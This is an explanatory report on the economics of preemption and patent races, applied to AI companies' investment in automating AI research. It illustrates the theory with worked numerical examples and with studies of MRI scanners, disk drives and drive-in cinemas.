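# How preemption dynamics shape investment in automating AI research

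## What preemption means and what AI companies are racing to build

In economics, preemption means investing sooner or more heavily than one otherwise would in order to beat a rival. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1980s for two situations. In the first, firms choose when to adopt an existing technology, as when a hospital decides what year to buy a scanner. In the second, called a patent race even when no patent is at stake, firms spend on research without knowing when it will succeed, and the first to finish takes all or most of the reward.

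The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are putting a good deal of effort into automated AI research, meaning AI systems that design, build and test better AI systems. A company that got this working well before its competitors might improve its products faster than they could from then on, and might stay ahead permanently. Fear of coming second is an obvious explanation for the spending, but companies also invest for reasons unrelated to a race, and the size of a budget does little to show which reason is behind it.

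### Investing because of a rival

Preemption means investing earlier than a company would without a competitor, in order to be first. Suppose two shipping companies are each considering a ferry line to an island where traffic is growing. Without a competitor, a company would open the line in year ten, because before then its boats would sail half empty. The size of the market and the cost of the boats determine that date. With a competitor, the first company to open gets the good berth and the regular customers, so its line is worth $10 million. The second company makes $4 million from the remaining passengers. Each year of opening before year ten costs $1 million in half-empty sailings. A company that expects its competitor to open in year ten therefore does better to open in year nine, because it makes $9 million instead of $4 million.

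The $10 million is the leader's payoff, before the cost of opening early, and the $4 million is the follower's. The prize is the extra value of finishing first instead of second, which is $6 million. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. A rival can lower the profit from not investing. A ferry company with no rival loses nothing by holding off this year, since it can open later on the same terms, but if it has a rival, holding off may leave it with the follower's $4 million.

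An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no firm can do better by changing only its own plan. If both ferry companies planned to open in year ten and split the route, making $7 million each, either could make $9 million by opening in year nine instead, so that pair of plans is not an equilibrium. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that, with two firms, this undercutting continues until moving first is worth no more than moving second, which economists call rent equalization. For the ferries, that happens in year four, when six years of losses cancel out the whole prize.

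The same paper contains two qualifications that matter for AI. Rent equalization does not generally hold in markets with more than two firms. And if the gain from preempting is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait until the late date that is jointly best for them, so having a rival does not guarantee a race.

It is uncertain when a research project will succeed. Economists describe this uncertainty with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a discovery or a disaster, happens, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 10% a month has about a 72% chance of a discovery within a year, and if the year passes without one, its chance in the following month is still 10%. Spending more raises the rate, which improves the odds of finishing first but does not guarantee it. A laboratory with twice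 its rival's hazard rate will finish first about two times in three.

Competition can also change investment without any race. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist with no fear of preemption has less reason to invest in a cheaper production process than a competitive firm, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already earns. *Product Innovation Incentives*, which builds on Arrow's result, finds that the monopolist can have more reason to invest when the innovation is a new product. Counting competitors is therefore a poor way to detect preemption. A more useful test is whether a firm would still invest as much and as early if it knew that nobody could get there first.

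Economists can sometimes use data to separate preemption from other effects of competition. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a study of when US hospitals bought MRI scanners, separates it from business stealing, the profit that a scanner draws away from neighbouring hospitals. A hospital would want that profit even if no neighbour threatened to buy first. Competition changed the adoption dates substantially, mostly through business stealing. Rivals can therefore have a large effect on an investment even when preemption accounts for the smaller part of that effect.

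### What the companies are trying to build

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The report defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Part of this work is engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, checking that the run does not crash and finding bugs. The rest is closer to science, such as coming up with hypotheses, deciding which experiments deserve computing power and interpreting strange results. The report counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. Full automation means that AI systems drive the entire process.

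Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case of automating AI research, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human researchers. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio regards both the explosion and recursive self-improvement as speculative. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. By the looser definition, recursive self-improvement has existed for years, because researchers have long used one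 generation of models to write code for the next. This report uses the stricter definition.

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. People still choose the goals and directions, and full recursive self-improvement has not happened.

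Experts disagree about how much further the automation of AI research will go. At the Georgetown workshop, participants with strong views tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. This disagreement matters less to a theory of preemption than it might seem, because a firm acts on the prize it expects. If the managers of two companies both believe that the first to automate research will pull away, they will race, even if the follower could have caught up within months.

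There is some direct testimony that AI companies think this way. Anthropic wrote that a pause in AI development would be hard to sustain because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." In a workshop report, Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate their research as fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects. Neither statement is a measurement, since Anthropic was describing the temptation to break an agreement, not explaining its own budget, and Toner and colleagues were making a forecast.

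Companies also have reasons to automate AI research besides preempting rivals. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for about $18,000 in computing costs and got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. People had picked the problem, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but even a company with no competitors would want research at that price. A company with shares to sell also has reason to show investors progress on research automation, whatever its rivals are doing. Salvaggio, writing just before Anthropic's stock-market listing, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom.

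Existing economic models of AI progress do not establish which motive dominates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "endogenizing the decision to automate AI R&D" as future work, meaning that its model does not yet explain why or when a company would choose to automate its research. Preemption is one possible explanation for that choice.

### Three predictions

If fear of coming second drives much of the investment in automating AI research, signs of that fear should appear in what companies spend, how they treat safety and what they publish.

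The first prediction is that preempting companies will spend on research automation before the returns would justify it, and will prioritise it over, say, features for customers, because they expect it to decide the race. High spending alone doesn't confirm this, since a large market would also lead companies to spend heavily. The two explanations differ in how they expect a company to respond to its rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) analysed a two-stage patent race between two firms and found that the leader spends more on research than the follower, and that both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. If AI companies' spending on research automation instead tracked their revenue and the price of computing power, and did not change when a competitor caught up or fell behind, that would count against preemption. So would a general willingness to wait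 until automation had paid for itself elsewhere, which is roughly the late adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole found possible when a firm gains little by preempting.

When tools improve quickly, companies have more reason to wait, so early spending is stronger evidence of a race. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, so a company could probably automate more cheaply next year what it automates at great expense today. This is a weaker reason to wait if the company's own spending produces the improvement. A lack of visible challengers would be hard to interpret, because there may be no race or the leader may have already preempted its rivals. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough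 to do this.

The second prediction is that companies will put less into safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, monitoring what AI agents do, and researching how to keep systems under human control. This work takes staff, computing power and time that a company could use to finish first. A company that delays for safety also falls behind alone, while everyone benefits if the delay prevents a disaster. Automating AI research may reduce safety work further, since Toner and colleagues expect it to produce fewer results that people can follow and to leave less time for reviewing them.

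Evidence against this prediction would be a safety share of staff and computing power that held steady or rose as competitors drew closer, or a company that held back a valuable model over a safety problem with a rival right behind it. Shares are more informative than totals because a company that doubles its safety budget while quadrupling everything else has still reduced safety work relative to the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides some of the necessary figures. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. The same figures from several companies over a few years might show whether companies give safety lower priority when a rival gets close, which a snapshot from one company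 cannot.

The third prediction is that companies withhold results. Research produces spillovers, which are knowledge that rivals gain without paying for it, through publication, imitation or staff who change jobs. Spillovers shrink the prize by helping the follower, so companies have a motive to prevent them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

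Yet the same company has also published some figures voluntarily. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Anthropic disclosed how much of its model research Claude was leading, and urged other developers to release comparable numbers so that the public would know more of what the laboratories know. This is limited evidence against pure secrecy, because knowing how far a competitor has got does not tell a company how to get there, and a leader may even gain from advertising its lead if that discourages the others. Publishing a working method for automating research, early enough for a rival to copy it, would be much stronger evidence against the prediction. Companies could also be secretive for reasons that have little to do with rivals. If they were just as secretive about facts that no competitor could use, such as how often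 their own agents misbehave, a wish to avoid embarrassment or regulation would explain the secrecy better than preemption does.

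## How the threat of coming second brings investment forward

The ferry companies in the previous section lost a fixed $1 million for each year they opened early. With a new technology, the main cost of moving early is usually that a firm pays more than it would if it waited. In Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 model, two identical firms each choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Neither can undo its adoption, each sees immediately when the other has adopted, and a firm earns more while it is the only adopter.

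### A worked example

Suppose two firms are each deciding when to adopt a technology. Adoption costs $120 million today, and the cost falls continuously at 20% a year. A sole adopter earns $10 million a year, two adopters earn $4 million a year each, and a firm earns nothing from this market until it adopts. Both firms discount future money at 10% a year. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives the formulas for a case like this one.

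Once the leader has adopted, the follower has nobody left to race, so it only compares the profit it loses by waiting with the money it saves. Waiting loses it $4 million a year. It also saves 30% of the current price a year, because the price falls by 20% a year and the unspent money earns 10%. The loss and the saving are equal when the price has dropped to $13.3 million, in about year 11.0, so the follower adopts then. This plan is worth $8.9 million to the follower in today's money, whichever earlier date the leader chose.

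The leader earns $10 million a year until year 11.0 and $4 million a year afterwards. If it adopts in year t, its payoff in today's money, in millions of dollars, is:

L(t) = 100e^(−0.1t) − 20 − 120e^(−0.3t)

The first term is the value of earning $10 million a year forever from year t. The second is what the leader loses when the follower arrives, and the third is the cost of adoption. If the leader were sure its rival would wait until year 11.0, it would adopt in about year 6.4, for a payoff of $15.1 million.

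But the rival would also prefer $15.1 million to $8.9 million. If one firm plans to adopt in year 6.4, the other can adopt a few days earlier and take nearly all of the leader's payoff, so the first firm has to plan for an even earlier date. Leading is worth $13.9 million in year 5 and $10.9 million in year 4, both better than following. In year 3 it is worth only $5.3 million, so both firms would rather follow. The undercutting therefore stops in about year 3.6, when leading and following are both worth $8.9 million, an outcome called rent equalization.

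| | Year of adoption | Price paid ($ million) | Payoff in today's money ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with no threat | 6.4 | 33.3 | 15.1 |
| Leader under threat | 3.6 | 58.7 | 8.9 |
| Follower | 11.0 | 13.3 | 8.9 |

The threat of coming second brings the first adoption forward by almost three years and costs the leader about 40% of its payoff. The leader spends that money on buying the technology while it is still expensive, so the follower gains none of it.

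Preemption brings adoption forward by more when a company gains more from being alone in the market. If a sole adopter earned only $5 million a year, the threat of preemption would move the leader's adoption from about year 9.9 to about year 8.9 and cost it only about $0.2 million. For an AI company, the gain from being alone is how much more it expects to earn while only it has automated research than after others have it too.

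Undercutting also depends on rivals seeing each other move. In earlier work by Jennifer Reinganum, firms made binding commitments to their adoption dates in advance. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, explains that the first adopter then earns more than the second. In the example, one firm would commit to year 6.4 and the other to year 11.0. The second firm would not gain by moving its date to just before year 6.4, because its rival would still adopt in year 6.4 and they would share the market almost from the start. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, a firm that sees its rival adopt first delays its own adoption until year 11.0, which makes it worthwhile to be first. A secret investment cannot cause a rival to wait.

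The example leaves out the danger that both firms invest at once. If both adopted in year 3.6, each would pay $58.7 million for a $4 million share of the market and lose about $13 million in today's money. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule this out by assuming that when two firms try to invest at the same instant, only one, chosen at random, succeeds. Nothing stops companies from building data centres at the same time, so the example may understate what a race costs them.

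A third competitor can make the first adoption later. Suppose that three adopters would earn $2 million a year each. Two of the firms now compete to be second, which brings the second adoption forward from year 11.0 to about year 8.6. The leader can expect less time alone, so leading is worth less, and the first adoption moves back from year 3.6 to about year 4.7. If a sole adopter earned only $5 million a year, the first two firms would adopt together in year 8.6, because a short period alone would not repay the higher price. (All three firms end up with equal payoffs here, unlike in Fudenberg and Tirole's general case, because a firm's income before it adopts does not depend on what its rivals have done.)

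Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption can lead firms to invest at about the same time even without learning from one another, though economists have often read such bunching as a sign of learning. If several AI companies start automating research in the same year, they may be racing, or they may all be responding to the same fall in costs.

### The value of waiting

Both firms in the example know exactly what adoption will earn. When the reward is uncertain, a firm that waits may learn that the investment is a bad idea before paying for it. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open option value, and it can make waiting worthwhile even when an investment already looks profitable.

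*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, working paper; published 2002) combines this option value with a patent race. Two firms each decide when to start research on the same invention. Starting costs a fixed sum, after which a firm has a constant hazard rate of discovery. The first to succeed gets the full value of the patent, which fluctuates randomly in the meantime.

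Suppose that starting costs $100 million, the hazard rate is 20% a year and the discount rate is 10%. The patent's value has no trend, but it typically swings by about 30% a year, which is its volatility. A firm with no competitor would break even on average if it started when the patent was worth $150 million. Weeds's formula implies that it should wait until the patent is worth about $290 million, because the value could easily fall again. If the volatility were only 10%, it should start at about $188 million.

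Firms lose most of this patience when they face a competitor. With the original volatility of 30%, the first of two firms starts when the patent is worth about $169 million, which is 13% above the break-even value instead of 93%. The second starts at about $367 million, if the first hasn't made the discovery by then. As the hazard rate gets very high, the option to wait disappears and the first firm starts as soon as it expects to break even.

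Under other conditions, competition makes firms start later than a firm with no competitor would. Once the leader begins, the follower has less reason to wait, because the leader may get the invention before the uncertainty clears up. Starting early may therefore provoke the rival into starting early too, and a firm that expects a fast enough response may prefer to wait. Weeds compares the two firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end and everybody sprints. Both firms then start at the same time, so a burst of research follows a long quiet period.

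Joint delay is more likely when the value of the invention is volatile, when discovery is slow and when firms discount the future heavily. In the numerical example, it would mean waiting until the patent was worth about $483 million. Both firms would be better off waiting, but investing before the other is too profitable for the delay to last.

It is hard to say which case is closer to automated AI research. The commercial value of the research is very uncertain, which favours waiting. But if a company expects results soon after it spends the money, the hazard rate is high, and that favours moving early. A lack of visible racing would not prove that the companies had no fear of each other, since in Weeds's model fear of starting a race is exactly what holds them back. (Fear of a disaster that would hurt every company is a separate reason for delay, and a later section covers it.)

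Weeds also worked out that if the two firms planned their research together, they would start one project before the other. The first would start later than when the firms preempt each other, but earlier than when they delay together. Competition can therefore make research begin too early or too late from the firms' own point of view.

This model simplifies research to a single stage, which matters a good deal for AI. A leader that has worked for five years without success is therefore no closer to a discovery than a follower that has just started. When a race has several stages, a leader can build a more lasting advantage.

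### When firms avoid the race

Like uncertainty about the reward, having little to gain from preempting can keep firms from losing their profits in a race to adopt first. As the previous section mentioned, Fudenberg and Tirole found that two firms may both wait in that case. This could not happen in the worked example, because firms earned nothing before they adopted and so had no profits to protect.

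Suppose instead that each firm already earns $3 million a year from an older technology. Adopting the new technology replaces this income, and a firm that has not adopted loses it as soon as its rival adopts. The other numbers stay the same. If both firms adopt, each firm's income rises only from $3 million to $4 million a year, so acting together, they would wait until about year 18 to adopt. Waiting that long is worth $31.1 million to each. A firm that adopted first, at the best time for it, in about year 8, would make $30.6 million because its rival would follow in year 11.0, so neither firm has a reason to go first.

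This restraint is fragile. If a sole adopter earned $11 million a year instead of $10 million, breaking away would be worth $31.8 million, and waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Racing is an equilibrium even with the original numbers. If each firm expects the other to preempt, the first adoption comes in year 3.6 again, and each firm makes $17.9 million. Fudenberg and Tirole argue that firms would reasonably choose the outcome that is better for both. Weeds agrees, and describes racing in such a situation as "attack as a means of defence". The argument seems less convincing when the firms distrust each other, since a firm that waits while its rival races does worse than it expected.

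According to Hendricks, joint waiting is most likely when the follower would respond soon after the first adoption. For AI, this means fast copying could discourage a race. A company that expects its rivals to have the same research tools within weeks has little to gain from getting them first.

Hendricks studied another way firms can escape early adoption, in which each firm slightly doubts that its rival is able to move first. Some firms are innovators, and others are imitators that can copy an adoption but cannot start one. Each firm knows only its own type. Suppose innovators were expected to adopt at the early date when leading and following are worth the same. If a firm let that date pass without adopting, its rival would conclude that it was an imitator and wait for the most profitable date. An innovator could therefore gain by waiting and being mistaken for an imitator. In equilibrium,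 two innovators both wait for a while and then adopt at random times, and one is certain to have adopted by the date that is best for a leader.

Even a very small doubt can produce a long delay. For a simple case in which the payoffs from leading and following both rise in a straight line, Hendricks derived the fraction of the racing period during which nobody adopts. It is:

q^((a − b)/a)

Here q is the probability that the rival is an imitator, a is the rate at which the leader's payoff rises with delay, and b is the rate at which the follower's does. Doubt about the rival delays investment most when both firms already gain a lot from delay. If q is 1% and the follower's payoff rises 80% as fast as the leader's, the firms hold off for about 40% of the period. If it rises half as fast, they hold off for 10%. If it does not rise at all, as in the first worked example, they hold off for only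 1%.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people do hold back in this way. Hendricks cites experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or let the game continue. In theory, the first player should end it immediately, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. A model in which players thought there was a small chance of facing an altruist fit the results well. The players were not companies with shareholders, so the experiments mainly show that strict preemption poorly predicts how people behave in a simple game. Leading AI companies would also find it hard to believe that their main competitors are mere imitators, given how often they overtake one another with new models.

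In all of these cases, the firms would still prefer to come first if it cost them nothing extra. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) describes a market in which the firm that comes second earns more. Both firms start with the same basic invention, which improves steadily while a firm keeps developing it. The first to enter the market sells a basic product and has the market to itself for a time. The other keeps developing and later sells a better product at a higher profit. The follower does not want to take the leader's place, so the leader can enter on the date that suits it best and neither firm wastes money on rushing.

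The leader accepts the smaller profit because its rival is prepared to outwait it, and it would earn even less if it delayed any longer. This happens instead of a race when the date on which leading would be most profitable comes before the date on which leading becomes worth more than following. In an example with customers who differ in how much they will pay for quality, Dutta and colleagues found that the dates fall in this order when those differences are large enough for a basic and an advanced product to sell side by side.

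Two of the model's assumptions fit automated AI research badly. The first is that each firm can adopt only once, which leaves the leader stuck with its basic product, but an AI company can keep replacing its AI models. The second is that a firm stops improving the technology when it adopts, but an AI company would automate research in order to improve faster. The model fits a company deciding when to release a particular product better than one deciding when to automate its research.

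### Measuring preemption

These models show that preemption can bring an investment forward by many years or hardly at all. To measure its effect in a real market, economists have to estimate what firms would have done if no rival could invest before them.

Philipp Schmidt-Dengler did this for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, in the hospital study mentioned in the previous section. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* uses data on US hospitals over time to compare adoption dates across places with different demand and numbers of competitors. Schmidt-Dengler used these differences to estimate how much a scanner cost and earned, assuming that each hospital chose its adoption date with its rivals in mind. He could then run the estimated model under other conditions to divide the cost of competition into business stealing and preemption.

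In the first worked example, an owner of both firms would adopt only once, in year 6.4, because two adopters together earn $8 million a year and a single adopter earns $10 million. Competition lowers the firms' combined payoff by about $17 million. About $11 million of this loss comes from business stealing, because the second firm adopts to take customers from the first. The other $6 million or so comes from preemption, which moves the first adoption from year 6.4 to year 3.6.

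For the hospitals, business stealing explained most of the change in adoption dates and profits, while preemption explained only a "significant but small share". An AI company may likewise automate its research because better models will win customers from its rivals, and this would be a good reason to automate even if the company were certain to come second.

Preemption had a larger effect in computer disk drives, though in a different form. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied how manufacturers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Across five generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents, which already made the older size, ever adopted the next one. Those that did were about two years behind the entrants, which had never made drives before.

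Igami wanted to know how three forces contributed to this gap. Incumbents had a reason to delay because the new drives would replace sales of their old ones (cannibalization). They also had a reason to hurry because each rival that adopted first would reduce the profit left for them. Finally, the cost of adopting might differ between incumbents and entrants.

The data came from *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual industry publication, and covered 259 firm-years (one observation per firm per year). Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then used the result to work out production costs and profits. Finally, Igami found the adoption costs that best explained when firms adopted, entered or left the market. In the model's units, adoption cost incumbents 1.99 and entrants 4.60, although entrants could recover 4.00 of this if they left the industry.

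Igami then simulated the industry with one force removed at a time. Each simulation measured the difference between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap between entrants and incumbents (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
| Equal adoption costs | 51.73 |

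Without preemption, the gap would have been 59% wider. Preemption therefore reduced the incumbents' delay rather than causing it. Cannibalization explains about half of the gap in this version of the study and at least 57% in the final journal article, Igami (2017), also titled *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*.

The estimates also show how preemption can produce a rush followed by a sudden stop. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the new drives in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, just before demand for them took off, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and entering was no longer worthwhile for another firm. If spending on automating AI research surged and the companies that had missed the surge then retreated, that would be better evidence of preemption than the surge alone.

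The 59% figure is less precise than it looks. To remove preemption, Igami assumed that firms took the future number of competitors as given, which also rules out any other attempt to influence rivals. The adoption costs have no standard errors, so their margin of error is unknown. The model also assumes that manufacturers correctly foresaw demand and production costs over 18 years. AI companies cannot do that, and Weeds's model shows that such uncertainty can either weaken preemption or turn it into joint delay.

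Cannibalization probably delays investment in automated AI research less than it delayed investment in new disk drives. A manufacturer that sold a 3.5-inch drive often lost the sale of a 5.25-inch one. A company that uses AI agents in its own laboratory doesn't lose a customer, though it may lose some sales of its older models when the research leads to a better one. If one of the main reasons for delay is weaker, even a moderate fear of coming second could greatly affect when companies invest.

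Researchers can also look for preemption without first estimating a complete model of an industry. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, a study of drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957, relies on the fact that early entry can only deter a competitor whose decision is still open. A small town will support few cinemas and a large city many, whoever arrives first, but in a mid-sized market an early entrant might deter a second. If owners were preempting each other, early entry should have been most common in mid-sized markets, and the data fit this prediction. The study estimates that strategic motives raised the number of early entrants in these markets by as much as 50%, but had no effect on the long-run number of cinemas.

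## When a small lead decides a race and when laggards catch up

Like Weeds's model, the earliest patent-race models are memoryless, meaning that past research gives a firm no advantage, so firms compete hard but never get ahead of each other. In later models, research builds up over time. In some of these, a firm that starts slightly late gives up at once, while in others it works harder than the leader. The outcome depends largely on how past research helps a firm and how soon rivals see each other's progress.

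### Races in which nobody gets ahead

Glenn Loury published an early model of this kind in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde modified it in 1980. Each firm's spending buys it a hazard rate of discovery. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms pay as they go and stop paying when somebody succeeds. A firm's expected payoff in today's money is:

V = (h₁W + h₂L − c) / (r + h₁ + h₂)

The firm's own hazard rate is h₁ and its rival's is h₂. The winner receives W and the loser receives L, so the prize is W − L. The firm spends c a year, and r is its discount rate. The numerator is the firm's expected return from each year of the race, which is its chance of winning times W, plus its chance of losing times L, minus its spending. Dividing by r + h₁ + h₂ turns this yearly amount into a total. A given yearly amount adds up to less when either firm is likely to finish soon, because the race then has fewer years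 left.

Suppose that the winner gets $100 million, the loser gets nothing and the discount rate is 10%. A hazard rate of 20% a year costs $5 million a year, and doubling the rate quadruples the cost. A firm with no rival would choose 20%, while two identical rivals would each choose about 29% and spend $10.6 million a year. A faster rival makes going slowly less attractive, since a slow firm would probably lose. It also reduces the total cost of spending at a high rate, since the race will be over sooner.

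Much of this spending is wasteful from the firms' point of view. If one owner ran both labs, it would spend only about $3.0 million a year on each, and each would be worth $30.5 million instead of $27.1 million.

In Loury's version, firms pay for the whole project in advance. Once two firms are racing, each additional competitor makes every firm spend less, because a firm that loses cannot get its money back. The discovery still comes sooner on average. AI companies have both upfront and ongoing costs. They pay for a data centre largely in advance, but they can stop paying for rented computing power if a project no longer looks worthwhile.

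Neither version has a term for past research. Fudenberg and colleagues object that a contest like this is hardly a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

### How a small head start can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues start with a model in which a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience. One firm begins slightly before the other, and neither can speed up its research. The reward is large enough for one firm to profit from researching until the discovery is made, but too small for two firms to do so. The later firm then drops out immediately, even though it could still win by luck.

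To see why, suppose that both firms carried on. Research loses money at first, when success is unlikely, and becomes profitable as experience grows. The leader would be the first to reach the point at which continuing is profitable even against a rival, and would never quit after that. The follower would still be losing money at that point, so it would have to leave. Because it can foresee this, it has no reason to invest in the first place. This holds however short the head start is, so economists call the result ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

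The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a race in which progress is certain but each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay. Suppose the first firm to complete three steps wins $100 million. In each period, a firm can take one step for $5 million, sprint two steps for $15 million, or do nothing. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. A firm with no rival would take one step at a time and make a profit of $85 million.

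Suppose that firm A has already taken one step and firm B has taken none. If A can see what B is doing and respond within the same period, B cannot win, because whenever B sprints, A sprints too and finishes. B therefore quits, and A takes its last two steps slowly for $10 million, which leaves it with $90 million.

If neither firm can see the other's effort until the period is over, A cannot safely go slowly, because B could sprint and draw level, with one step left for each. Both would then sprint, since the firm that went further would win, and each could expect $35 million (half of the $100 million, minus $15 million). B would therefore willingly spend $15 million to catch up. But if A always sprinted, B would quit and A would be wasting money.

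In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. A sprints with probability 4/7, and B quits with probability 11/12. B catches up less than 4% of the time, but the risk lowers A's expected payoff from $90 million to $85 million. If A were two steps ahead, B would quit whether or not A could see B's work.

The waste is greatest when the firms start level and cannot see each other's current effort. Each firm sprints for two periods and spends $30 million, and then a coin toss decides the winner. Their combined expected profit is $40 million, less than half of what a single firm would make.

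As the delay in seeing a rival's work shrinks, a follower must be closer behind to catch up, and the outcome approaches ε-preemption. Secrecy can therefore keep a follower in a race it would otherwise abandon. It also lets the follower gain on the leader unseen, which gives the leader a reason to watch its rivals closely.

### Races with several discoveries

A follower can also leapfrog through luck. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. The less experienced firm may happen to make the preliminary discovery first, and the former leader may then quit. Both firms can therefore have reason to compete in a race that would otherwise have ended at the start.

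In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up. To see why, suppose that winning the $100 million in the earlier memoryless race now takes two discoveries instead of one, with the same research costs for each.

| Position | First firm's spending ($ million a year) | Second firm's spending ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
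| Both need two discoveries | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| First firm needs one, second needs two | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Both need one discovery | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The leader spends more because its next discovery wins the race, which raises its payoff by about $55 million. The follower is one discovery behind, so its next discovery only brings it level, which is worth about $24 million. It has about a 15% chance of winning from this position. If it draws level, both firms spend heavily because whoever makes the next discovery wins.

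In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers found the same general pattern in longer races, so a leader tends to get further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance. In the table, however, two firms that start level spend little while the reward is far away, and if the race stays close, they spend the most near the end.

### When the follower works harder

Many real followers do not fade away like this. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which had a long head start in sequencing human DNA. The project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, but Celera had a draft of the genome by 2000. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, uses this example to argue that the older models leave something out.

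In Doraszelski's model, research does two things. It may produce the discovery immediately, and it adds to a stock of knowledge that may produce the discovery later. The hazard rate is:

h = λu + γz^ψ

Here u is the firm's current effort and z is its stock of knowledge, which shrinks as the firm forgets. λ measures how much current effort contributes, and γ measures how much accumulated knowledge contributes. The exponent ψ determines whether each addition to the stock contributes less than the one before (ψ below 1), the same amount (ψ equal to 1) or more (ψ above 1). If γ is zero, past research has no effect and the race is memoryless again.

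Doraszelski solved the model numerically, mostly for races that last three years on average and in which the loser gets a fifth of the winner's payoff. When ψ was 1 or ½, the follower always spent more than the leader. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend less because it has a good chance of success even if it does little further research, while a firm with a small stock depends on its current research.

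When ψ was 2, the leader spent more at first, because knowledge became more productive as it accumulated, but the follower spent more once the two firms had enough combined knowledge. When ψ was 1 or ½, competition was also fiercest when the firms were unequal, the opposite of Harris and Vickers's result.

How much a firm already knows also affects how it responds to a rival's progress. A firm with little knowledge cuts its spending when the rival learns more, but a firm with enough knowledge spends more, even if it is behind, because the race will probably end soon and it can afford a short burst of spending. A more valuable reward makes this increase more likely. If the loser can copy the discovery at once and earn as much as the winner, both firms spend too little, because each would rather let the other do the work.

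These models disagree because some assume that a lead replaces further effort, while others assume that it makes further effort more valuable. An AI company whose past research kept producing improvements without further work could reduce its effort. If each improvement made the next round of research more productive, the leader would have more reason than anyone to keep spending. The next section covers whether leads in AI compound this way.

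### Incumbents and entrants

The firms in these races had no existing business to protect. Economists have disagreed about whether incumbents or entrants are more willing to invest. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year, and two firms sharing the market would earn $4 million each.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the incumbent has more to gain. If an entrant gets the new technology, the incumbent's profit falls from $10 million to $4 million a year, so keeping the entrant out is worth $6 million a year. The entrant would gain only $4 million. The incumbent can therefore outspend the entrant, and may do so even for a technology it never intends to use. The incumbent has more to gain whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined.

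Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that nobody knows when research will succeed. Until somebody makes the discovery, the incumbent keeps earning $10 million a year from its old product, so, as in Arrow's argument, it has less reason to hurry than an entrant that earns nothing. Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than the entrant if the new product would drive the old one out of the market, leaving the winner as the only seller.

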